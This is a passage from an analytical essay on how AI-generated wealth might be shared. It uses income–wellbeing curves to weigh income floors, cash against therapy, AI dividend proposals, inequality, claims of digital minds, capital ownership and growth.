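With $1 million, a donor could double the incomes of 1,000 people on $1,000 a year, or of 20 people on $50,000. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling adds 0.69*b* to a person's wellbeing, whatever their starting income. Helping the poorer group therefore adds 693*b* in total, 50 times the 13.9*b* from helping the richer group.

For other values of the curvature, the ratio is 50^*η*, because one group's incomes are 50 times the other's. The poorer group gains more on every shape:

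| Shape | Gain for the poorer group, compared with the richer group |
|---|---|
| Each dollar adds less, with nothing more known | More than 1 time as much |
| Logarithmic (*η* = 1) | 50 times |
| Ceiling (*η* = 1.26) | About 140 times |
| Threshold at $75,000 | About 85 times |

If wellbeing stops rising at $75,000, half of the money given to the richer group adds nothing to their wellbeing, because that half raises their incomes from $75,000 to $100,000. Even a curvature of 0.35, the low figure that fits the $10,000 gift experiment, gives a ratio of about 4.

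Waste could not easily reverse the comparison either. On the logarithmic curve, the poorer group would still gain more wellbeing in total even if 98% of the money were lost on the way to them. Lower prices widen the gap further. If things cost half as much where the poorer people live, and their $1,000 incomes are stated in terms of what they would buy in the United States, doubling one of those incomes takes only $500.

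### A national floor and a global floor

An income of $1,000 a year is $2.74 a day, slightly below the $3.00 line that now defines extreme poverty. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts 826 million people below that line in 2026, about a tenth of the world's population, and the World Bank's *Poverty* gives 811 million. Few of them live in rich countries, so an American floor and a global floor would help almost entirely different people.

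Giving each poor household exactly what it lacks would cost about 0.08% of world output a year, but officials would need to know what every household has. Surveys in poorer countries typically cover at most one person in 10,000. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates the cost of a programme that works without this knowledge. It uses surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to train algorithms that set each household's payment from facts an official can check, such as what a house is made of.

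Cutting extreme poverty in those countries from 13% to 1% would cost $211 billion a year. That is four times what the same reduction would cost with perfect information, because some money goes to people who are not poor. But it is only 19% of the roughly $1.1 trillion it would cost to pay everyone there a basic income at the poverty line.

The researchers estimate a worldwide cost of $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output. These figures use an older poverty line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. The $3.00 line raises the cost by 64%, to roughly $500 billion if the same increase applies worldwide. The estimates ignore any effect of the transfers on prices or growth, and assume that governments don't cut other help for the poor to fund the transfers.

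A floor in the United States would cost far more. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider paying each person $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone, in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* This would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. The government could recover part of that by taxing better-off recipients.

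A targeted American floor would be cheaper still but would raise wellbeing much less per dollar than a global one. Lifting one American from $10,000 to $15,000 costs $5,000 and adds 0.41*b* on the logarithmic curve. The same $5,000 could double the incomes of five people on $1,000 and add 3.5*b*, more than eight times as much.

There are still reasons of politics and loyalty to prefer a national floor, although the income curve gives no reason to limit the floor to one country. A government answers to its own voters and already has the means to pay them. People may also owe more to fellow citizens than to strangers, especially if those citizens are losing their jobs to AI.

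### How much is enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a well-known moral case for floors in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Frankfurt thought that it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that once everyone does, it doesn't matter morally if some have more. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. In one of Frankfurt's examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If the medicine is divided equally, each person gets four units and everyone dies, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

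According to Frankfurt, a person has enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with no more than they have. This can be true of someone who is satisfied with life, but also of an unhappy person whose troubles more money would not relieve. Someone with a high income and severe depression might therefore have enough money without having a good life.

Critics reply that any line between enough and too little is arbitrary. If the line is at $30,000, a person on $29,999 has a claim to help and a person on $30,001 has none, although their lives are almost the same. Moving the line doesn't solve the problem, because a low line leaves out people who are still struggling, and a high one counts someone on $60,000 as deprived along with someone who can't afford food.

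Setting the floor at a satiation point would still be arbitrary, because the proposed points run from $75,000 to $200,000 in the United States alone, and Killingsworth suspects that happiness keeps rising beyond $500,000. If the satiation point rises as countries get richer, AI-driven growth could also raise the floor while governments were still trying to reach it.

Even the lowest of the American figures, $75,000, is far too high for a global floor today. World output in 2023 was about $107 trillion, and an equal division of it would give a household of four roughly $53,000.

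A satiation point would show where money stops helping, but a government setting a floor on a limited budget needs to know where money helps most. Under all four shapes, it helps most at the lowest incomes, and the relationship between income and wellbeing doesn't have to change at the income where the payments end.

The objection therefore weakens Frankfurt's principle more than it weakens the case for floors. In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), the philosopher Paula Casal distinguishes the claim that it is important for people to reach the threshold from the claim that inequality above it doesn't matter. A government can act on the first claim with a rough threshold, but the second requires a threshold where something really changes, and researchers have not found one in the surveys.

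Using a rough poverty line may sacrifice very little wellbeing. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* describes any poverty line as "inherently arbitrary" and tests how much this matters by comparing payments designed to close the gap below the line with payments designed to raise the average logarithm of consumption. If consumption stands in for income, that average is average wellbeing on the logarithmic curve. The poverty payments raise it by only 1% less.

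How the floor changes over time could matter more than where it starts. Under American law, pensions rise with prices rather than wages once someone has retired, so Dynan and colleagues expect retirees to fall further behind workers if AI speeds up growth. Suppose people compare themselves with others, and a percentage rise in average income lowers their wellbeing half as much as the same percentage rise in their own income raises it. If average income doubles while the floor stays the same, people living on the floor lose as much wellbeing as they would from a 29% cut in income. The floor would have to rise by 41% to prevent that loss.

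### Cash, therapy and other services

Some causes of misery, such as depression, are hard to fix with cash, whether or not the 2023 reanalysis is right that unhappy people gain little from income above $100,000. A floor might therefore need to include mental health care.

The income curve shows how much a treatment must raise life satisfaction to do more good than giving someone its price in cash. Suppose a course of therapy costs $1,000 and, as before, life satisfaction rises by 0.6 points for each unit of log income. The table shows how much $1,000 in cash would raise someone's life satisfaction for a year.

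| Yearly income | Gain from $1,000 in cash, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.003 |
| $20,000 | 0.03 |
| $1,000 | 0.42 |

If therapy lifted one patient in ten by a point for a year and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.1 points. That easily beats cash for people on $200,000 or $20,000, but not for people on $1,000. If surveys exaggerate the effect of money, as the American trials suggest, therapy needs to achieve even less to beat cash in rich countries.

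Whether therapy does more good than cash depends partly on its price relative to the patient's income. For someone on $1,000 a year, a $50 course has to beat a gain of only 0.03 from cash, so cheap therapy can compete with cash even for very poor people. The Happier Lives Institute, which ranks charities by the wellbeing they produce, estimated in 2024 that two African talking therapy programmes delivered by lay people do about five or six times as much good per dollar as cash from the charity GiveDirectly.

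GiveWell, another charity evaluator, discounted the trial results more heavily and estimated in 2023 that one of the two programmes, StrongMinds, was little more than twice as good as cash. The following year it raised its estimate of the value of cash three- to fourfold, largely because cash also benefits the recipients' neighbours. And in the Kenyan trial that directly compared cash with a more expensive form of therapy, only cash helped. So it is still unclear whether therapy or cash is the better use of money for very poor people. The case for adding mental health care to a floor is stronger in rich countries, where $1,000 in cash does so little.

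Another reason for a floor to include medical care in general is that people's needs differ so much. A payment of $15,000 might be enough for a healthy person but far too little for someone with cancer. Insurance or a public health service can direct money to whoever falls ill. The need for such coverage would become more urgent in the United States if AI destroyed many jobs, because, as Dynan and colleagues point out, many Americans would lose the health insurance that comes with their work.

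*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) lists three general reasons for a government to provide something directly instead of giving people cash to buy it: people may choose poorly, their purchases may affect others, or the government may be able to supply it more cheaply in bulk. Universal basic services, a proposal to provide all necessities free, would extend direct provision to food and housing. The reasons are weaker there, since tastes differ and shops already supply food efficiently.

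Officials can also choose badly for other people. At a public panel in October 2025, staff from GiveDirectly and the AI company Anthropic discussed how to share AI's wealth. Caitlin Tulloch, GiveDirectly's senior research director, described an antipoverty programme in Central America that gave families chickens, among other things, and failed because the chickens died. Tulloch did not conclude that cash should replace services, because cash helps most where there are already schools and roads to markets.

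The panel also discussed whether to pay cash monthly or all at once. GiveDirectly's chief executive, Nick Allardice, said that in its Kenyan trial, people who received one or two years' income in a single payment did better on nearly every measure than people who received the same total over three years. Many of them had invested it in a business or in education. That is a good reason to give poor people lump sums now, but a weaker one in an economy where AI does most of the work, because a new business or qualification might no longer earn much. A monthly payment protects people even if they have nothing worth investing in.

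### Proposals for AI-generated wealth

Technology executives often call for a guaranteed income but seldom say how large it should be. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's call for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government", which does not include an amount. Trammell and Ho observe that a basic income set at a fixed share of national output would become a high income if output grew enormously. A payment of $15,000 a person would rise to $75,000 once output per person had grown fivefold. That would take about 10 years at the 18% growth in Korinek's AGI scenario, and about 80 years at 2%.

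The most detailed plan from an AI company, Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026), proposes tying American policy to the unemployment rate. If unemployment reached about 10%, the government would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to displaced workers who had used up their benefits. If it rose above its historical peaks, benefits would gradually stop depending on people's former wages and move towards a common floor.

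On the logarithmic curve, the same money produces more total wellbeing when it is paid as a common floor. If one unemployed person receives $60,000 and another $20,000, paying each of them $40,000 instead raises their combined wellbeing by 0.29*b*. But the person who loses $20,000 may need it to pay a mortgage, which is a reason to make the change slowly.

Anthropic lists a basic income only as a candidate for the most severe case and says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for that case. Its chief executive, Amodei, goes slightly further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. According to the same document, Anthropic has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, not to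 payments to the public.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, released in April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically when disruption passed a set level, as well as a public wealth fund that would pay its returns to citizens. The Decoder reports that OpenAI does not say how to finance the fund, and Futurism objects that the fund would tie people's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and favours giving people a stake in AI.

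Politicians have proposed dividends too. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. The government would take half the stock of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and Sanders expects the resulting fund to be worth $7 trillion. *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (Axios, 2026) covers the congressional candidate's plan to combine direct payments with job training and oversight of AI. In Britain, Byrne, a member of parliament, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

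The table compares the main American proposals with Alaska's dividend, which the state has paid out of its oil wealth since 1982. The Alaska figures come from Fortune (2026).

| Policy | What people would get | Source of the money | Who would get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Jobless benefits that converge on a common floor; perhaps a basic income | Possibly taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use | Americans, mainly those without work |
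| OpenAI's fund | A share of the returns, of unknown size | Undecided | Every citizen |
| Sanders's bill | About $1,000 a year | Half the stock of large AI companies | Every American |
| Basic income in Dynan and colleagues' example | $15,000 a year | More than $5 trillion a year from the federal budget | Everyone in the United States |
| Alaska's dividend | $1,200 in 2026 | A $91 billion fund built on oil revenue | Residents aged one or older |

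Sanders's dividend would be too small to live on, and even $1,000 a year is optimistic. That amount depends on the fund paying out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, although OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. Cheques for about 340 million Americans would use up nearly all of the $350 billion. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the same 5% would also help provide health care, education and housing.

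A basic income large enough to live on raises the opposite problem, because a government might scrap existing benefits to pay for it. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, who found that this would shift money from poor households to middle-income ones, and towards people who are neither old nor disabled and have no children. For example, replacing American retirement benefits with a $15,000 basic income would cut the average retiree's public pension by more than a third.

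At the October 2025 panel, Saffron Huang of Anthropic's societal impacts team objected that a basic income is an unambitious use of so much wealth. People might receive just enough to live on and have little power to stop the government from cutting it, because the government would no longer depend on taxing their work. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But today's pensioners worked before they retired, and they vote alongside workers who expect to need pensions themselves. Whether support would last without those conditions also depends on who owns the capital.

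Many Americans would prefer a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. Dynan and colleagues report a survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine a future in which machines did almost all paid work. When asked how to make sure that people had an income, 39% chose a public jobs programme and 31% chose a universal monthly payment. Only 6% wanted the government to provide no general help, so respondents mainly disagreed about what kind of floor to have.

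Most of these plans cover only one country. Anthropic says its principles are meant to apply globally, but its proposals are for the United States. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues instead for a global dividend. Scope matters because the $350 billion a year in Sanders's bill is more than the $304 billion that would cut extreme poverty to 1% worldwide.

Allardice told the panel that the focus on American jobs was a mistake while about 800 million people lived in extreme poverty. GiveDirectly has started raising money to give every person in Malawi a single large payment. The plan would cost $5 billion, and by October 2025 the charity had raised $250 million.

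## Equality: whether narrowing gaps raises total wellbeing

Pursuing equality goes further than setting an income floor, because it also means narrowing gaps between people who already have enough to live on. If wellbeing follows the logarithmic curve, the gain from closing those gaps can be calculated exactly.

### The cost of inequality on the logarithmic curve

If each person's wellbeing is *a* + *b* ln *Y*, average wellbeing is *a* plus *b* times the average of ln *Y*. Whenever incomes differ, that average is lower than the logarithm of average income. The difference between the two is a measure of inequality, the mean log deviation:

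*D* = ln *M* − average of ln *Y*

Here *M* is average income. *D* is zero when everyone has the same income, and it grows as incomes spread out. Average wellbeing is therefore

average *W* = *a* + *b*(ln *M* − *D*)

If two people have incomes of $20,000 and $180,000, their average income is $100,000, but their average wellbeing is the same as if each had $60,000, so *D* is ln(100,000/60,000), or 0.51. Splitting their total income equally would raise average wellbeing by 0.51*b*. Without redistribution, the same gain would require both incomes to grow by 67%, to about $33,000 and $300,000.

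Moving $40,000 from the richer person to the poorer one halves the gap between them and produces 83% of the wellbeing gain from closing it completely. The logarithmic curve therefore supports reducing large gaps much more strongly than eliminating small ones.

In *Inequality and Subjective Well-Being*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2018) derive this formula and estimate that *D* is about 0.3 in the United States. Americans would then have the same average wellbeing with 26% less total income if they shared it equally.

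The gain from equality looks small in points of life satisfaction. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, removing all income inequality in the United States would add 0.18 of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. In the textbook chapter *Income*, Layard and De Neve (2023) prefer a slope of 0.3, partly because happier people may earn more, and put the gain in a typical advanced country at 0.12. Their approximation overstates *D* when incomes are very unequal. If incomes follow a bell curve on a log scale, as economists usually assume, the exact formula gives a gain of 0.09.

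The gain is small because income has only a modest effect on life satisfaction, which also limits the gain from growth. Every American would need about 35% more income, or 15 years of growth at 2%, to match the gain from equal shares. Individual gains and losses also differ from the average. At a slope of 0.6, a person whose income rises from $20,000 to $100,000 gains almost a full point, while a person whose income falls from $180,000 to $100,000 loses a third of a point.

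Comparison with others would make equality more valuable relative to growth. If wellbeing also falls by *c* for each unit of log average income, the formula becomes

average *W* = *a* + (*b* − *c*) ln *M* − *bD*

Growth now has a weight of *b* − *c*, while inequality keeps its full weight of *b*. If *c* is half of *b*, giving the two people equal shares raises wellbeing as much as 178% growth would, instead of 67%. This assumes that people compare themselves with the national average. If they care about their rank instead, equality has no such advantage, because the average rank never changes.

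### Evidence from unequal countries

Stevenson and Wolfers also found, using Gallup data from 2006 to 2009, that life satisfaction is lower in more unequal countries, with a correlation of −0.4. But unequal countries also tend to be poor, and after adjusting for income per head, they found a correlation of only about −0.1, which they could not distinguish from zero. Nor could they distinguish it from the formula's prediction, because *D* varies so little between countries compared with average income.

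A much larger body of evidence points to no effect. *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (LIVES Centre, 2026) describes an analysis of 168 studies covering more than 11 million people. On average, the effect of living in a more unequal place on wellbeing and mental health was so close to zero that the researchers could rule out a meaningful one. Sommet and Elliot (2022) had reached the same conclusion for the United States in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*.

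These findings are good evidence against the popular idea that inequality makes everyone in a society unhappier, for example by eroding trust, but they are weak evidence against the formula. In the formula's basic version, inequality harms people only through their own incomes, so a study that compares people on the same income in equal and unequal places should find no difference in wellbeing. Even without adjusting for income, the formula predicts that two places whose *D* differs by 0.1 will differ by only 0.06 of a point in life satisfaction.

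Nicolas Sommet, who led the analysis, concludes that governments should focus on lifting people out of poverty rather than on inequality itself. The income evidence supports that priority, since the poorest people gain most per dollar on every curve. But the analysis did not test whether moving a dollar from someone earning $1 million to someone earning $100,000 raises total wellbeing.

### Equality when everyone is rich

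Suppose AI multiplies every income by 100, so that the two people have $2 million and $18 million. The ratio between them is still nine to one, so *D* is still 0.51, and on the logarithmic curve equal shares add exactly as much wellbeing as before. On other curves, the gain changes by a factor of 100^(1 − *η*):

| Shape | Gain from equal shares after incomes rise 100-fold, compared with today |
|---|---|
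| *η* = 0.35 | 20 times as large |
| Logarithmic (*η* = 1) | The same |
| Ceiling, *η* = 1.26 | 30% as large |
| Ceiling, *η* = 2 | 1% as large |
| Threshold at $75,000 or $200,000 | Zero |

A threshold therefore removes the case for equality only once everyone has passed it. With a threshold of $75,000 and today's incomes, the richer person can drop from $180,000 to $100,000 without losing any wellbeing. Equal shares therefore raise average wellbeing by 0.66*b*, more than they do on the logarithmic curve.

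As incomes rise, growth and equality lose value at the same rate, so a ceiling on wellbeing doesn't favour growth over equality. At *η* = 2, dividing income equally between the two people raises total wellbeing as much as increasing both their incomes by 178%, whether they start with thousands or millions.

But AI is unlikely to multiply every income by the same factor. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite values for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If wages disappeared and people lived on returns from wealth, with wealth distributed as it is now, the Gini index for income would rise to about 0.75.

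Using Stevenson and Wolfers' conversion, which assumes the same bell-shaped pattern, *D* would rise from about 0.31 to 1.32. Before counting any growth, average wellbeing would fall by as much as if everyone lost 64% of their income. Even this estimate leaves out households with no wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so on this curve the loss from one person having no income would outweigh any gains to everyone else. That result shouldn't be taken literally, but it means the argument for equality starts with a minimum income for everyone.

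### A dollar at $40,000 and at $4 million

Killingsworth applies the same reasoning to American incomes in *The Price of Happiness* (2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, the predicted gain in happiness from spending a given sum on raises is 100 times as large when the money goes to people earning $40,000 as when it goes to people earning $4 million.

The figure of 100 is the ratio of the two incomes, and it assumes that the logarithmic curve continues far beyond Killingsworth's data. If the curve bends towards a ceiling with *η* = 1.26, the figure would be about 330. With *η* = 0.35, which fits the experiment with $10,000 gifts, it would be 5.

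Killingsworth also stresses that each person still gains from getting richer. But a 10% raise for someone on $4 million costs $400,000, which would pay for 10% raises for 100 people on $40,000. Killingsworth thinks this helps explain why inequality persists, because it never makes sense for the rich to stop wanting more, even though their extra money would do far more good for people with lower incomes.

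Killingsworth offers a similar explanation for why Americans have not become happier as their economy has grown, which is that the richest gained most. In the two-person example, an extra $20,000 raises average wellbeing by 0.35*b* if it goes to the poorer person but only 0.05*b* if it goes to the richer one. This could explain a slow rise in happiness, but for happiness not to rise at all, comparison with the rich or some unrelated change must have cancelled the gain.

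### Whether the 2023 study undermines redistribution

Capra and Kniesner, by contrast, infer from the 2023 reanalysis of Killingsworth's data that moving income from relatively happy people with high incomes to relatively unhappy people with lower incomes would not raise total happiness. They base this on happiness rising more steeply with income in the first group, where the slope is 1.92 (above $100,000, at the 70th happiness percentile), than in the second, where it is 1.32 (below $100,000, at the 30th percentile).

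But the slopes from Killingsworth and colleagues are per unit of log income, so dividing each slope by a person's income gives the gain in happiness that goes with an extra dollar. For a happy person on $200,000, an extra $1,000 goes with a gain of 0.0096 points on the 100-point happiness scale. For an unhappy person on $50,000, it goes with a gain of 0.0264 points, nearly three times as much. Capra and Kniesner's inference holds only when the richer person has less than 1.45 times the income of the poorer one. It could apply to people on $110,000 and $90,000, but redistribution mostly moves money across much wider gaps.

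Capra and Kniesner's preference for redistributing through taxes and transfers does not depend on the slopes. Suppose a regulation would cost richer people $100 and give poorer people $50, while a tax would cost richer people the same amount but give poorer people $80. The tax is better whatever the value of *η*. This reasoning favours taxing companies that profit from AI rather than, for example, forcing them to keep workers whom machines could replace.

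The legal scholars Zachary Liscow and Cass Sunstein reply that governments rarely use taxes this way. If the tax will never pass, the choice is between the regulation and nothing, and the $50 could be well worth its cost. This is a disagreement about politics and administrative costs, so happiness surveys cannot settle it.

### Equality as a means and as an end

In the 2023 slopes, an extra dollar at an income of $200,000 is associated with about 1.6 times as much additional happiness at the 70th percentile of happiness as at the 30th. If money caused that difference, a government that cared only about total happiness, and could see how happy each person was, would give more money to happier people. The econometrician Roger Koenker, whom Capra and Kniesner quote, joked about "redistribution schemes from the sad to the glad". Most people would reject such a scheme because they care about how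 happiness is distributed as well as the total.

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this concern in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* He starts from a case by Thomas Nagel in which parents can help either a healthy child or a child who is much worse off. They could benefit the healthy child more, but Nagel thinks helping the other child is more urgent. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, considers only the size of the benefit, and so values equality only as a means to that total. Every calculation in this section so far has treated equality this way.

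Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. Parfit's main challenge to them is the levelling-down objection. If a disaster destroyed the wealth of everyone who is well off and helped nobody, egalitarians would have to say that it made the world better in one way, which most people find hard to accept.

A moderate egalitarian can answer that the losses outweigh the gain in equality, so the disaster is still bad overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this isn't enough, because it is implausible that the disaster improved anything. Larry Temkin defends the egalitarians in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, arguing that an outcome can be bad in some way without being bad for anyone. For example, if cruel people flourish while kind people suffer, the cruel people's good fortune may make the outcome unjust even though it harms nobody.

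Parfit describes an alternative called the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. On this view, a disaster that helps nobody is not good in any respect, even if it narrows gaps. The view also differs from the claim that a dollar does less for the rich. Parfit bases priority on the idea that extra wellbeing matters less morally the better off a person already is, so the view would favour the worse-off child even if money benefited both children equally.

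In practice, giving priority to the worse off adds less to the case for redistributing money than the income curve does, because wellbeing varies less than income. On the logarithmic curve, an extra dollar raises life satisfaction nine times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $180,000. If their life satisfaction scores are 6 and 7.3, and the moral weight of a point is inversely proportional to a person's current score, priority raises that ratio only to about 11.

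Giving priority to people with low wellbeing matters more when they are not the people with low incomes. If the person on $180,000 scores 3 and the person on $20,000 scores 8, a one-point gain for the richer person counts 2.7 times as much. Even with that extra weight, a dollar would do more good for the poorer person. Priority for unhappy rich people is therefore a reason to fund treatment that works for them, not to give them cash.

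If people compare their incomes with others', losses among the rich could make other people feel better, which complicates the levelling-down objection. In the formula with *c*, destroying a dollar of someone's income raises total wellbeing if their income is more than *b*/*c* times the average. If *c* is half of *b*, this applies to anyone with more than twice the average income. But giving the dollar to anyone below that level does more good than destroying it, so even strong envy would be a reason to share AI-generated wealth rather than prevent its creation.

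### Incentives and power

Redistribution can reduce total income, because taxes can make people work, save or invest less. The gains calculated for equal shares leave out this loss, but the logarithmic curve can be used to work out how large a loss would be worth accepting. In the two-person example, an extra dollar raises the poorer person's wellbeing nine times as much as the richer person's, so transferring the first dollar raises total wellbeing even if 88 cents of it is lost. Complete equality would not lower average wellbeing unless combined income fell by more than 40%, to below $120,000.

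A lasting cut in growth is more dangerous than a one-time loss. If complete equality in the United States reduced annual growth from 2% to 1%, the lost income would cancel the gain from equality after about 30 years. Partial redistribution avoids much of this risk because it achieves most of the gain with lower taxes.

If AI did most of the work, discouraging people from working would do less economic harm, but discouraging investment could do more. Growiec and colleagues warn that owners can avoid taxes by moving capital abroad or using creative accounting, so high taxes on capital may need international cooperation. Land cannot be moved, and taxing it barely affects its supply. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of all income, so taxes on them could not replace taxes on capital.

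Inequality also gives some people power over others, which the income curve does not measure. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed workers, and those workers lived close together, could read and could strike. If machines did all the work, people could no longer press their demands by striking. If drones could replicate themselves, the richest people might also be able to turn their wealth into political control.

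This argument relies on history rather than a measured effect, but it applies even if wellbeing stops rising at an income of $75,000. Someone who owns half of a country's machines could endanger people who live comfortably. Growth wouldn't remove the danger, because that person would still own half if everyone's wealth doubled. Voting rights, competition law and limits on political spending might contain some of this power without equalising incomes, though the owners would have the motive and the means to weaken them.

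### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Equal shares produce the most wellbeing only if everyone turns resources into wellbeing at about the same rate. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what would follow if some AI systems were conscious and turned resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people do. It calls such a mind a super-beneficiary.

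A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a human brain and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. It might need no food or housing, and its designers could leave out the boredom that dulls human pleasures. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month would keep ten digital minds running for a year. If a month of life is worth the same to a person and a digital mind, that energy does 120 times as much good when it runs digital minds.

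The reasoning that supports transferring money from rich people to poor people would then also support transferring it from people to machines. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would have to transfer everything and let humanity die out. Less extreme principles also lead to problems. If digital minds had the same right to a basic income as people and could copy themselves quickly, equal payments would have to shrink until a person could no longer live on them. A government could prevent this by limiting copying or favouring humans, but either would be hard to justify if digital minds had the same moral status as humans.

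Giving priority to the worse off would partly protect people against the competing claims of digital minds, because a mind already in constant bliss would have a weaker claim to more. But it would not limit the claims of digital minds that were badly off, such as those facing deletion after a short life.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds they call super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because the total would be so large.

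Whether humans would be that satisfied depends on how wellbeing rises with income. If resources grew ten-billion-fold, 0.01% of them would make humans a million times richer than now. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, that share would give humans only 60% of the improvement they would get from keeping everything. If wellbeing approaches a ceiling, with *η* = 1.26, they would get about 97%, and if it stops rising at a threshold, they would get all of it. The compromise is therefore much easier to accept if human wellbeing levels off.

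### Who should own the capital

If most income comes from capital, a government can narrow gaps either by taxing the owners and paying everyone else, or by making everyone an owner. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital:

- Philanthropy gives them none. They depend on the owners' continued goodwill.
- Universal basic income gives them a little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate the owners.
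- A sovereign wealth fund, which holds shares on behalf of the public, gives them more. The state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves.
- Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own, so that dividends and votes do not pass through the state.
- Universal basic capital with kill switches would also let citizens shut down machines that they own, as workers can now withdraw their labour by striking.

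Trammell and Ho include the last proposal mainly to show how far the idea could go, and they acknowledge that devices for disabling vital equipment would be very risky. They also acknowledge that the order is not strict. A democratic fund that voted forcefully might control companies better than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote.

People could instead receive cash and buy shares if they wanted, but some would save too little, and many of the most valuable AI companies may be open only to large investors. Each person's choice about whether to own shares also affects everyone else, because widely spread ownership makes it harder for a few people to dominate.

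Growiec and colleagues compare the proposals by their effect on inequality in a model where production needs both physical capital and thinking, which either people or AI can do. Once AI can do all the thinking, software becomes abundant, hardware such as computers and robots becomes the scarce input, and the owners of hardware receive nearly all income. A tax on the use of AI models might reduce inequality at first, but it would eventually raise almost nothing relative to the economy. Taxes on hardware, or shared ownership of it, would keep reducing inequality.

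They measure inequality by the variance of incomes relative to the average, and conclude that a basic income does not reduce it by itself, so the effect depends entirely on how the government pays for it. However, an equal payment does reduce the kind of inequality that lowers average wellbeing on the logarithmic curve. If each of the two people in the earlier example receives an extra $20,000, their incomes become $40,000 and $200,000, and *D* falls from 0.51 to 0.29. The source of the money still matters a great deal.

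The table combines the two comparisons. The effects assume that AI does all the work.

| Proposal | Who controls the capital | Effect on inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use, paid out as a basic income | Private owners | Almost none in the long run |
| Tax on capital, paid out as a basic income | Private owners | Narrows income gaps, but not gaps in ownership |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots, paid out as a dividend | Private owners, under a state limit on the total | The same, with less room for tax avoidance |
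| Sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends | The state | Narrows income gaps and reduces private ownership |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens | Narrows gaps in both income and ownership |

A capital tax and universal basic capital could give people the same incomes, but a tax would give the largest owners reason to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby for payments that grow more slowly than the economy. Under universal basic capital, citizens would own shares and receive a growing income without a new vote each year. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these shares, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

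Transferring the shares also has a drawback, because investors who have lost part of their companies once may expect it to happen again and invest less. But the transfer need not be complete. If the incomes of $20,000 and $180,000 came entirely from capital, sharing half of that capital equally would leave the two people with incomes of $60,000 and $140,000 and achieve 83% of the possible gain in wellbeing.

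Ownership could matter even more for countries that have no large AI companies. Growiec and colleagues point out that much of the income from AI in such countries may go to foreign owners, whom local governments would struggle to tax. A public fund could buy shares in foreign AI companies and receive dividends. The poorest countries, which have the most to gain, also have the least money to buy shares, so they would probably need others to give them a stake.

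## Growth: how much a larger total can make up for a smaller share

People who put growth first argue that enlarging total income does more good than dividing it evenly. If AI makes an economy 100 times as large, someone whose share falls by nine-tenths still ends up with ten times as much as before. A government that slows growth to protect people's shares could therefore leave even the poorest worse off than they would otherwise have been.

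### A small share of a very large total

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, illustrate this with a payment of $40,000 a year to everyone alive, which would have cost about $300 trillion, or two to four times world output. If output were 50 to 75 times as large, the same payments would take only 5% of it. Output would grow that much in about 25 years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek's AGI scenario, and in about 200 years at 2%.

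A state rich enough to end poverty abroad with 0.1% of its output would do far more good by raising its foreign aid from nothing to 0.1% than from 0.1% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. They conclude that the priority in a very rich world is to make sure nobody's share is zero.

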